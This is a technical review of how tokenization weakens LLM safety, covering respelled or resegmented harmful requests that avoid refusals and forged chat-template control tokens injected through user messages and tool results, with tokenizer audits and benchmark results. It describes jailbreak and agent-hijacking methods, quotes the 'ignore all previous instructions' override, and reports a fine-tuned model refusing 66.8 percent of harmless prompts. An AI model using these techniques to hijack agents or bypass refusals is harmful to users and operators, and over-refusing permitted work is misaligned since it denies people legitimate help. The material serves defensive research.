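Li and colleagues measured the tendency to refuse at the first token of the response. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, $z$, and higher scores mean higher probability. With $R$ a set of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $A$ a set that typically opens a helpful answer, such as "Sure", they define

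$$\text{gap} = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{a \in A} z_a.$$

A positive gap suggests that the model will refuse. Extra spaces turned the gap negative for 80 to 100 percent of the harmful requests that each model had been inclined to refuse. A program placed the spaces to turn the gap negative, so the rates show what deliberate placement can do rather than the effect of ordinary typing errors.

A negative gap doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, because the first token doesn't determine the rest of the response. Of 167 responses with a flipped gap, an automated judge rated 30 as harmful, 50 as partly harmful, and 87 as not harmful.

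Several controls suggest that the effect comes from altering the dangerous words themselves. Li and colleagues tried about 520,000 single-letter substitutions on four models. Every substitution changed the tokens, but only 13 to 25 percent changed the gap noticeably, and the sensitive positions were mostly in safety-relevant words. In another test, they altered either one dangerous word or one neutral word per attempt. After 200 attempts per request, the share of requests that had avoided a refusal was 16 to 28 percentage points higher with dangerous words altered, on all six models tested. When a judge checked for actual harm, altering dangerous words was more effective on only four of the six.

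These controls don't fully separate fragmentation from misspelling, since altering a dangerous word changes its letters as well as its tokens. Geh and colleagues changed only the segmentation and kept the letters the same, and harmful compliance still rose. Segmentation alone can therefore weaken refusals, but it is unclear how much of the effect of respelling comes from segmentation. Testing respelled and resegmented versions of the same requests on the same models would help to answer that.

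### Does safety training cover only canonical input?

Geh and colleagues attribute their result to the scale of training. Pre-training uses so much text that the meaning of a string carries over to many of its segmentations. Safety training is a small adjustment afterwards, and its effect may not extend far beyond the canonical sequences it used. Li and colleagues similarly explain their result for respelled text by the contrast between messy pre-training data and clean safety data.

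There is good evidence that refusal comes mostly from the later stage of training. In three model families, Li and colleagues measured average gaps on harmful requests of 1.6 to 2.6 in the base models and 9.0 to 15.7 in the tuned models. Models also still understand some fragmented words. Across the five families, they recovered 30 to 60 percent of 20 dangerous words from their broken forms.

The evidence about the training data is less direct. Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts, but these datasets are only proxies for the private data used to train the tested models. The scanner was also unreliable on lightly altered text. It detected every test prompt with ten or more inserted spaces but only 53 percent of those with six, and one of the paper's successful examples has eight.

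Taken literally, the explanation doesn't apply to respelled text, because that text reaches the model in canonical form. A better version would be that safety training covers only the usual tokens for dangerous words.

Missing data alone doesn't explain why refusal carries over less well than fluency. The instruction data in Zheng and colleagues' experiments was also canonical, yet the ability to respond fluently carried over to input with one token per character. One possible reason is that a fluent answer needs only the gist of a request, while a refusal depends on recognising a few particular words. Li and colleagues also found that most layers push the model towards compliance, and a few late layers outweigh them. A modest weakening of those late layers could be enough to make the model comply.

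### Training on varied segmentations

If models handle unfamiliar segmentations badly because their training data lacked them, adding them should help. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94 percent correctly, but only 6.1 percent when an attacker chose the segmentation of each question. After fine-tuning on randomly varied segmentations, it answered 69.6 percent correctly under the same attack, with no meaningful loss on canonical input. Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, not refusals.

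Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with a broader test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, with up to 30 segmentations of each, and tested it in all 27 languages. In the best version, accuracy rose from 78.3 to 81.8 percent on canonical input and from 71.8 to 74.8 percent on random segmentations. The relative loss from random segmentation barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.6 percent, although they call the method an effective mitigation. Training on 30 identical canonical copies of each question instead increased the loss to 9.4 percent, so varying the segmentations at least kept the gap from widening as much.

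For refusals, the closest experiment is Li and colleagues' training on respelled requests. They altered half of the harmful training prompts in the same ways as the attack and paired them with refusals. Supervised fine-tuning on this data cut the attack success rate on Gemma-3-4B from 14.0 to 1.5 percent. It also made the model refuse 66.8 percent of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, up from 6.0 percent.

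Preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt, didn't cause this over-refusal, but it didn't reliably stop the attack either. On Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded between 20 and 37 percent of the time after four training runs that differed only in random seed, compared with 35 percent before training. All of these runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so more extensive training might do better.

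Baser and colleagues found a similar trade-off when updating facts a model had learned. Fine-tuning suppressed the old answer across segmentations better than targeted editing did, but it disturbed related knowledge about five times as much. In both cases, the change that worked on unusual input also affected things the developer wanted to leave alone.

Letting the model reason before it answers may reduce this problem. With reasoning switched on, the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 5.5 to 1.5 percent of 200 harmful requests, a difference of only eight requests. Li and colleagues think the model reconstructs the intended words in its reasoning before it decides whether to refuse.

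## How can ordinary text turn into a control token?

With the default settings of widely used software, anyone whose text ends up in the prompt can produce a reserved id by writing its marker, even though they cannot control how the tokenizer splits an ordinary word such as "lower".

### From marker to reserved id

Suppose an operator runs the weather chat on gpt-oss with Hugging Face's tokenizer at its default settings. The record from the weather service contains the temperature and the visible characters of the marker that closes a message. The template copies the record into the chat between its own markers, producing one string. Before byte-pair encoding starts, the tokenizer searches that string for entries in the added-token table. It finds two closing markers, one inside the record and one that the template wrote after it, and emits id 200007 for both.

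In the token ids, the tool's message ends in the middle of the record. If the service also writes out the markers that open a message, the rest of the record can look like a new turn from the user or the system. Users can also end their own messages early by accident if they paste documentation about chat templates into a chat.

The simplest text that breaks the threat model's safety condition is a marker's literal spelling. Yang and colleagues trace the flaw to using the same encoder for the template, which must be able to specify control tokens, and for message content, which must not.

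A marker's two possible encodings are another case of one string with several token sequences. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, give the example of Qwen3's start-of-turn marker. Its twelve characters become one reserved id if the table matches them and six ordinary tokens if it doesn't. Both encodings decode to the same text, so a text-only log is identical in the two cases.

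The search runs every time a program encodes text. An application may encode a marker in a message as ordinary tokens, but if a later component decodes the prompt and encodes it again with default settings, the marker becomes the reserved id. Dong and Qin found this by accident in the Llama outputs that they left out of their counts.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A careless web application builds a command by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the data and runs what follows as part of the command.

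In August 2024 the AI researcher Karpathy argued in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* that tokenizers have a weakness similar to SQL injection. With Hugging Face's default settings, the Llama 3 tokenizer converted an end-of-text marker in an input string into the reserved token id 128001. Karpathy guessed that around half of all code that handles such text had related bugs, because the settings are subtle and poorly documented.

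The comparison is accurate about the cause. In both cases a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string, and a parser then looks for structure in that string with no record of who wrote each part. The remedies are similar too. Database programmers send the command and the data separately, and Karpathy wants encoders to stop parsing markers out of strings, so that only dedicated code can add control tokens.

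The database analogy is less accurate about the consequences. A database runs whatever command it parses, while a language model has only learned to associate a reserved id with a new turn and may or may not act on it. Karpathy warned only that a stray control token takes the model outside the chat formats it was trained on, with undefined results. Separating commands from data also protects a language model less than a database, because the model may follow an injected instruction written in ordinary text without any control token, whereas a database doesn't execute a sentence stored in one of its fields.

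In 2023 the security researcher Carlini, in *little bobby endoftext*, described a chatbot that went wrong when the end-of-text marker appeared in its input. Carlini compared this to null-string injection, in which an attacker slips an end-of-string character into data so that a program ignores the rest. The suspected cause was that the base model had learned one token for the end of a document, the chat model probably used a different one for the end of a conversation, and the surrounding code checked only for the second.

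Two attacks published in 2024 used chat markers for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. As Zhan and colleagues summarise them, *ChatBug* steered models with inputs that deviate from the chat template the models were trained on, and *Virtual Context* inserted control tokens to make existing jailbreaks more successful. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, but now anyone who writes a web page or email that an agent reads can also put markers into someone else's chat.

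### What libraries do with a marker in the text

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option, `split_special_tokens`, that makes them treat special tokens in their input as ordinary text. It is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*. The software developer Willison (2024) tried it on Phi-3, an open-weight model from Microsoft. The marker for an assistant turn became the single id 32001 with the option off and six ordinary tokens with it on.

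The similarly named `add_special_tokens` controls whether the tokenizer adds control tokens of its own, such as one for the start of the sequence. It has no effect on markers already in the text. Karpathy finds both names confusing and recommends turning the first option on and `add_special_tokens` off.

The splitting option applies to all text in a tokenizer call, regardless of where a marker came from. If a program renders the whole chat and then encodes it with the option on, the tokenizer also splits the template's own markers. The option therefore helps only if the program encodes untrusted text separately and adds the genuine control tokens itself.

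By default, the `encode` function in OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error when the text contains a marker. A developer can avoid this error in two ways. Listing the marker in `allowed_special` makes the library convert it into its reserved id, while removing it from `disallowed_special` makes the library encode it as ordinary text. Only the second is safe for untrusted text, and PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, uses it. A separate function, `encode_ordinary`, always encodes markers as ordinary text.

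With Google's SentencePiece, whoever trains the tokenizer decides whether ordinary text can produce a special token. Both "user-defined symbols" and "control symbols" have reserved ids, but text can trigger only the user-defined ones. According to the library's example notebook, user-defined symbols are easier for experiments, but control symbols should be used in production so that users can't change the model's behaviour by typing them.

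| Library and setting | Result for a marker in the text |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, default | Reserved id |
| Hugging Face, `split_special_tokens` on | Ordinary tokens if the marker has the special flag, otherwise reserved id |
| tiktoken, default | Error |
| tiktoken, marker in `allowed_special` | Reserved id |
| tiktoken, marker removed from `disallowed_special` | Ordinary tokens |
| SentencePiece, user-defined symbol | Reserved id |
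| SentencePiece, control symbol | Ordinary tokens |

Partly for security, Mistral AI changed how it marks instructions. Its first models used ordinary text as markers, so a user could type the same text and break the template. Later tokenizers use control tokens. According to Mistral's *Control Tokens*, these exist only as ids, and the strings in the documentation are only names for people to use. Mistral's library encodes each message separately and then puts the control token ids around the result.

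This protection depends on the software, so the same model can lack it when run with a different library. According to Mistral, its own library converts a request directly to ids, while Hugging Face's first builds a string. When Yang and colleagues ran a recent Mistral model with standard tokenization, markers in a message became reserved ids.

Serving engines inherit the behaviour of the tokenizer they call. For models with Mistral's tokenizer, vLLM passes chat requests to Mistral's encoder, and its developers warn in a code comment against using plain `encode` for chats. vLLM can behave differently for other models. When Zhan and colleagues tested six markers on vLLM 0.11.0, all six reached the model as reserved ids, both from user messages and from tool results.

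The engine llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, has a template system that can track where text came from. It produces a list of pieces rather than a single string, and if a developer turns labelling on, each piece is labelled as input or not. The server can then use the labels to decide where to look for markers. Text combined with the template's "join" operation keeps the input label only if every part had it, so a mix of trusted and untrusted text is treated as trusted.

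Other template software leaves the problem to its users. The documentation for ochafik's *minja.hpp*, a small template library used in GPT4All and Docker Model Runner, lists protection against prompt injection among the things the library doesn't attempt. It explains that there is no standard way to escape a marker, and it recommends no particular clean-up because each model reacts differently.

### The special flag

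The Hugging Face option `split_special_tokens` misses some control tokens. The tokenizer matches every entry in its added-token table, but the option affects only entries whose special flag is on. A marker with the flag off still becomes its reserved id, and Zhan and colleagues point out that the library gives no error or warning.

Markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning often lack the special flag, probably because the flag also affects which tokens appear in the decoded text. Programs usually tell the decoder to skip special tokens when it decodes a model's output, which removes clutter such as end-of-turn markers. But an application that looks for a tool call in the decoded text needs the tool markers, and the decoder would remove them if they had the flag.

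A developer described this dilemma in the Hugging Face forum thread *Are special_tokens the only tokens guaranteed to be atomic?* Registering new tokens as special stopped the tokenizer from splitting them, but the developer wanted them to stay in the decoded output. Neither of the audits below asked model developers why they leave the flag off, so this explanation is an inference from how the library works.

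Tool use doesn't require leaving the flag off. In the templates that Yang and colleagues examined, six of Qwen3.8-27B's eight control tokens lacked the flag, but all twelve of Ministral-3-8B's had it, although that model also has a separate role for tool results. A serving engine can find tool calls from the token ids before decoding them into text, as OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss describes.

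A developer can also remove the flag by accident. Hugging Face's tokenizers keep a list of extra special tokens, and supplying a new list replaces the old one by default. The old tokens stay in the added-token table but lose the flag. Hugging Face warns that the old tokens then start to show up in decoded output. `split_special_tokens` probably no longer splits them either, so a fine-tuned model could be more exposed than the one it came from.

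### Two audits of popular models

Yang and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both examined popular chat tokenizers on Hugging Face's model hub and published their results in September 2026.

Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers could load only by running code from the repository, which left 256. To find each model's control tokens, they rendered test conversations and noted which added tokens the template produced. Then they put the markers into a user message, alone and in several variations, and checked whether the tokenizer produced a reserved id.

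The audit found that ordinary text could forge control tokens in all 256 tokenizers when passed directly to the encoder. Most applications instead use a function that applies the template and encodes the chat in one step. Karpathy and Willison had both suggested that this function might be safe, and Willison had asked for confirmation. The audit found that text could forge control tokens through this function too, in 99.6 percent of the tokenizers.

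With `split_special_tokens` on, 56.6 percent were still forgeable. The markers that most often survived were those for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The rate varied a great deal by vendor:

| Family | Tokenizers | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
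| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |

Several of these groups are so small that one model can change the percentage a lot. The Qwen figure is based on more data, and Qwen's models account for 50 of the 145 tokenizers that the option failed to protect.

Yang and colleagues also altered the markers in 16,415 ways, for example by changing capitals, inserting spaces or invisible characters, and applying Unicode normalisation. By default, 27.3 percent of the altered strings still produced a reserved id, and 5.1 percent did with the option on. Some alterations probably changed nothing, because normalisation leaves plain ASCII markers as they are. The figures therefore don't show how often a marker whose spelling did change still produces a reserved id.

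Zhan and colleagues looked only at what the option misses. They took the 400 most downloaded models on the hub that had a chat template and loaded without custom code. For each model, they encoded every added token's marker with the option off and on, and noted the markers that produced the same single id both times. They kept those that belong to tool use or reasoning and that an attacker could place by writing them in a message.

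Of the 400 models, 255 (64 percent) had at least one such marker. The number per configuration ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10, and Qwen3 and Seed-OSS-36B had 6 each. Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss had none, which agrees with the zeros for Meta and OpenAI in the other audit.

Many popular models share a tokenizer, often because one is a fine-tuned version of another. Zhan and colleagues therefore grouped tokenizers that behave identically and found the gap in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations. This is 49 percent of configurations, compared with 64 percent of models, because a configuration with the gap is used by about eight models on average and the others by about four.

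The headline numbers look inconsistent, but they answer different questions:

| Question | Share | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Can text forge any control token with default settings? | 256 of 256 tokenizers (100%) | Yang and colleagues |
| Can it still do so with the option on? | 145 of 256 tokenizers (56.6%) | Yang and colleagues |
| Does the option leave a tool or reasoning marker exposed? | 255 of 400 models (64%) | Zhan and colleagues |
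| The same, with each configuration counted once | 33 of 67 configurations (49%) | Zhan and colleagues |

Only the second and third rows are similar enough to compare, and their figures, 56.6 and 64 percent, are not far apart. The samples differ, since Yang and colleagues kept 256 of the top 400 while Zhan and colleagues continued down the ranking until they had 400. They also counted tokens differently. Yang and colleagues counted only tokens that the template produced in their test conversations, while Zhan and colleagues excluded any token that the template would have put in the prompt anyway. Zhan and colleagues call their result a lower bound because an attacker can still use an excluded token to add a boundary in the wrong place.

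Both audits cover tokenizers as downloaded, so they don't show how many running services are exposed. An operator may encode messages separately or filter them first. Both audits exclude models that need custom tokenizer code.

### Can a control token appear in message content?

Both audits contradict the claim that special tokens "can never appear inside message content", if it is meant to cover all chat models. The claim comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), one of some papers that describe the problem as solved. The paper's reason is that the tokenizer turns a marker typed by a user or a tool into several ordinary tokens.

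The statement is true where the interface enforces it, as Mistral AI's own library does. So does any service that encodes messages with tiktoken's `encode_ordinary` or rejects text that contains a marker. The statement is false for common self-hosted setups, including the vLLM version that Zhan and colleagues tested. Edelman and colleagues mostly studied hosted commercial models, where it is more likely to hold. Their experiments don't depend on whether it is true, because they used imitation markers made of ordinary tokens, which models often treated as real.

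Outsiders can't easily check a hosted service for this problem, because it doesn't show them the input ids. Karpathy found that ChatGPT could not repeat the end-of-text marker when asked to. This suggests that the service handles the string specially, but it could be either deleting the marker or passing it to the model as a control token. An operator can check directly by sending each marker through the full serving path in a test message and looking for its reserved id in the tokens that reach the model.

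## How much of a forged marker's power comes from the reserved id?

A forged marker can influence a model through its reserved id, which marked every real turn boundary in training, and through its characters, which look like a boundary even when the tokenizer splits them into ordinary tokens. An operator can remove the id by encoding untrusted text separately, but the characters remain, so how much this helps depends on which of the two the model reacts to. The two teams that audited tokenizers also measured this, and their results seem at first to disagree.

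### Testing agents with poisoned tool results

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks for agents. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. This is a different group from the Zhan and colleagues who audited tokenizers. In one case, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark gives the agent this prewritten tool result and tests how the agent responds. In the 510 direct-harm cases, the attack succeeds if the agent calls a harmful tool, such as one that transfers money or unlocks the front door. In the 544 data-stealing cases, it succeeds if the agent fetches private data and then sends it to the attacker.

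*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark closer to real use. It simulates four applications (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), and the agent has to choose its own tools and often call several in a row. The injected text appears where an outsider could realistically put it, such as in the body of an email. A program then checks the application's state, such as an account balance, to see whether the attacker's goal was reached. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of task and attack, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

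### What a forged chat template adds

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, started with a standard injection, which tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and then gives the attacker's task. They put the first part in a forged system turn and the task in a forged user turn, using each model's own markers. This raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on three of AgentDojo's applications and from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent.

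The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain injection but followed the wrapped one in 57.3 percent of cases, while Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5 to 17.7 percent. Chang and colleagues think Grok-2 was less affected because its template has no strong role markers to imitate.

These results combine the effects of a marker's text and its reserved id. Chang and colleagues accessed the models through hosted interfaces, so they couldn't see which tokens the models received.

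Two of their smaller experiments address the question more directly. In one, they rewrote the template in lookalike Unicode characters, which should prevent the markers from becoming reserved ids. The attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8 to 17.5 percent on Qwen3 and from 51.4 to 0.3 percent on gpt-oss, matching the plain injection on both models. But the rewriting changed the text as well as the ids, so the drop can't be attributed to the ids alone. In the other experiment, they altered a tenth of the template's characters at random, and the attack still beat the plain injection on three models. A twelve-character marker would survive such changes intact about 28 percent of the time, so this result doesn't show that the ids are unnecessary.

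### The same text with different ids

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the ids. They ran open-weight models on their own servers, so they could choose the tokens themselves. Into each InjecAgent tool result they put a forged block that closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then opens a user turn. They compared four versions of each prompt:

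- **Reserved:** the markers become reserved ids, as they do by default.
- **Split:** the markers become ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved ids, but some ordinary words in the tool result are cut into smaller tokens, so that the prompt has exactly as many tokens as the split version.
- **Plaintext:** the same instruction has plain role labels such as "System:" and no markers.

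The first three versions decode to identical text. The matched version is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a longer or unusual token sequence could change the model's behaviour by itself. Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{matched}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{split}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. It measures how many percentage points of success the attacker loses when the markers lose their reserved ids.

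Each attack type had 400 cases, which were run three to five times on each model. A case counted as a success if the model's next response called the attacker's tool. For data stealing, fetching the data was apparently enough, whether or not the agent then sent it.

| Model | Attack | Identity gap | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 8.1 | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
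| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 0.5 | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 58.2 | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 50.2 | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 60.0 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 65.5 | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 58.6 | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
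| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 39.3 | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% |

The reserved and matched versions never differed by more than 1.7 points, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. The ids made a difference of 39 to 66 points on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, plain role labels work better for an attacker than markers that have lost their ids.

Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8.1 points for direct harm and one too small to distinguish from zero for data stealing. Forged markers still help the attacker on this model, because the split version beats plain role labels by about 50 points. Their effect here seems to depend on their spelling. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter inside each split marker, the direct-harm result fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed by less than 10 points on every other model.

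The 8-point gap on Qwen3-8B is specific to that model and the original forged block. One alternative block closes the tool's turn, adds a short assistant message and puts the instruction in a user turn. It succeeded in about 94 percent of cases with or without reserved ids. Another ends with a forged assistant message agreeing to the task, and had a gap of 18.8 points. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points with the original block. On Llama-3.1 the gap was between 54 and 62 points for all three blocks.

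The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo's longer tasks, partly because the attacks succeeded less often to begin with. Over 409 combinations of user task and attack, the gap was 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. Splitting the markers still cut the attack success rate by more than half in some tasks, from 19.1 to 6.7 percent for Llama-3.1 in banking and from 30.2 to 4.7 percent for Qwen3-8B in travel.

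### Replacing the vector behind the id

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the marker's vector, the row of the embedding matrix that its id selects. They kept the reserved version of each prompt and replaced only the vector at each marker's position. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across all 510 direct-harm cases.

| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
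|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| That of another control token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| That of the most similar ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average over the marker's ordinary tokens | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| For comparison: split version | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On Llama-3.1, the vectors of a different control token and of a similar ordinary token worked almost as well as the marker's own. The model apparently reacts to a region of the embedding space rather than to a single exact vector. This matters for defence because an attacker can type ordinary tokens, including ones whose vectors are close to a marker's.

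The test is less informative for Qwen3-8B because the reserved and split versions differed by only 6 points in this experiment, leaving little for a replacement vector to restore.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Zhan and colleagues also looked at whether instruction tuning gives reserved ids their influence by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Base models don't end their turns, so counting their tool calls would not be a fair comparison. Instead, each prompt ended partway through a tool call, just before the tool's name. They measured the model's score for the attacker's tool minus its score for the user's tool, and the table shows how much higher this difference was in the matched version than in the split one.

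| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Instruction tuning increased the preference for reserved markers in all three pairs, and none of the base models had a clear preference. This fits Zhan and colleagues' explanation that reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries in the chats used for this training, so the model learns that a new instruction may follow. But the scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect on attacks. Seed-OSS has the smallest positive score, yet its direct-harm success fell by 58.6 points when its markers were split.

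Reasoning also changes the result. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and when Zhan and colleagues switched this off, the direct-harm gap grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with reserved ids became slightly more successful, but the split version's success rate fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, mainly because the model more often made no tool call. On Qwen3-32B the gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 it hardly changed, but the split version rarely succeeded there even with reasoning.

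Zhan and colleagues conclude that a reserved id takes effect without much reasoning, while a split marker works only if the model infers from the text that a new turn has begun. Reasoning therefore helped the attacker with split markers, but it helped the defender in Li and colleagues' small test with respelled harmful requests. Both results could occur because reasoning makes a model better at recognising fragmented text, so that it refuses when the text is a dangerous word and obeys when it is a forged turn boundary.

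### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already compared reserved and split markers and found almost no difference. They selected cases in which a forged template hijacked Qwen3-8B and a plain injection did not. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered the probability of the target tool call from 100.00 to 99.99 percent, while removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05 percent. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on particular special tokens.

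When Zhan and colleagues split markers into single characters on their own test cases, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate fell by 54 percentage points. They attribute the contradiction with Deng and colleagues' result to what each study measured. A probability that starts near 100 percent can barely move even when behaviour changes a lot. To test this, they wrote the opening of a tool call into the prompt and measured how likely the model was to continue with the attacker's tool. Splitting lowered this probability only from 99.998 to 99.860 percent on Qwen3-8B, much as Deng and colleagues had found, but from 95.5 to 55.7 percent on Llama-3.1.

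The forced opening also skips the step where the model decides whether to call a tool, which is where many split attacks fail. The replication may not be exact, because Deng and colleagues in one place describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call.

The 54-point loss also overstates how much the reserved id helps the attacker. On the same model, the attacker lost only about 8 points when the markers were split into the tokenizer's usual pieces. Most of the 54 points therefore come from breaking the markers into single characters, which probably makes their spelling harder for the model to recognise. Deng and colleagues were right that visible form matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B, but their measurement covered only one model and couldn't show that the ids don't matter.

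### Separating appearance from id in a user message

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison outside the agent setting. In the three routine language tasks, they ended a user message with an injected instruction that asked only for a fixed string as the reply. In the main attack, which they call a forged turn, the injected text closes the user's turn, adds a one-word assistant reply and opens another user turn with the instruction. They tested the instruction without markers, with markers as ordinary tokens, and with markers as reserved ids. They ran each version with the task-only system message and with the defensive one, which adds a direction to treat the user message as data.

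| Model | Task only: no markers | Task only: ordinary tokens | Task only: reserved ids | Defensive: no markers | Defensive: ordinary tokens | Defensive: reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
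| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 62.4% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 69.9% |

With the task-only message, the markers' appearance raised the success rate by 30.4 points on average, and their reserved ids added only another 7.1. Even misspelled markers succeeded 93.0 percent of the time, so the exact spelling hardly mattered. The 7.1-point average comes almost entirely from Ministral, where the ids added 32.8 points. On the other four models, markers made of ordinary tokens already succeeded at least 98 percent of the time, so the ids could add very little.

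A second injected instruction, worded as a request for a verification code, succeeded even more often without any markers, in 85.0 percent of cases. The markers' appearance raised success by 7.0 points, and the reserved ids lowered it by 1.2 points.

With the defensive message, the ids matter more than the markers' appearance, adding an average of 26.5 points across the five models compared with 9.7 for appearance. Most of the ids' effect comes from two models. Removing the ids cut the forged turn's success from 98.3 to 50.0 percent on Llama-3.1 and from 99.0 to 23.3 percent on Ministral. Both models followed the defensive sentence when the injection was plain text, but almost always ignored it when a reserved id seemed to end the user's message. Nearly every attack failed on Gemma and worked on GPT-OSS, regardless of the ids.

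Even with the task-only message, forged tool results succeeded far less often when their markers lost the reserved ids. The success rate fell from 33.1 to 7.4 percent, averaged over the two models with a separate tool role. The drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, where the rate fell from 66.2 to 14.5 percent; the attack almost never worked on Ministral. With the defensive message, the rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 53.4 to 0.7 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model has no reason to believe a tool result unless reserved ids mark it as one. An attacker would gain little from forging tool results, though, because the same instruction in plain text succeeded more often on Qwen3.8-27B under both system messages.

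Removing the reserved ids doesn't always help the defender. With the task-only message, it raised the average success rate of forged system turns from 46.9 to 68.0 percent.

### Why the two papers differ

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both papers, and it allows a fairly direct comparison. One of the alternative blocks that Zhan and colleagues tried has nearly the same form as the forged turn that Yang and colleagues used, with a short assistant message followed by a user turn. The results were nevertheless far apart:

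| Experiment on Llama-3.1-8B | Reserved ids | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tool call, block inside a tool result | 100.0% | 45.4% |
| Fixed string as reply, block inside a user message, task-only system message | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| The same with the defensive system message | 98.3% | 50.0% |

The model and the form of the block can't explain the difference between the first two rows, which leaves the requested action, the location of the attacker's text, and the rest of the prompt. A model has little reason to refuse to print a harmless string, and instructions normally come from user messages. It should be more likely to refuse a harmful tool call requested by a tool result. The third row supports this reading, since one defensive sentence brought Yang and colleagues' result close to Zhan and colleagues'.

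The reserved id seems to matter most when the model has a reason not to comply and the marker's text alone often fails. If the text alone nearly always succeeds, an experiment can't detect what the id adds. This applies to most of Yang and colleagues' results with the task-only message, to Deng and colleagues' probability, and to the block that succeeded 94 percent of the time on Qwen3-8B.

The effect of reserved ids also varies by model. With the defensive message, markers made of ordinary tokens succeeded only 41.2 percent of the time on Qwen3.8-27B, and reserved ids raised this by less than 5 points despite ample room for an increase. Qwen models seem to recognise forged turns largely from their text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) claim more broadly that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds and not by its label. Edelman and colleagues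 also had success with imitation markers on hosted models. But the broader claim is too strong as a general rule, since changing only the ids removed much or most of the attack's effect on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS.

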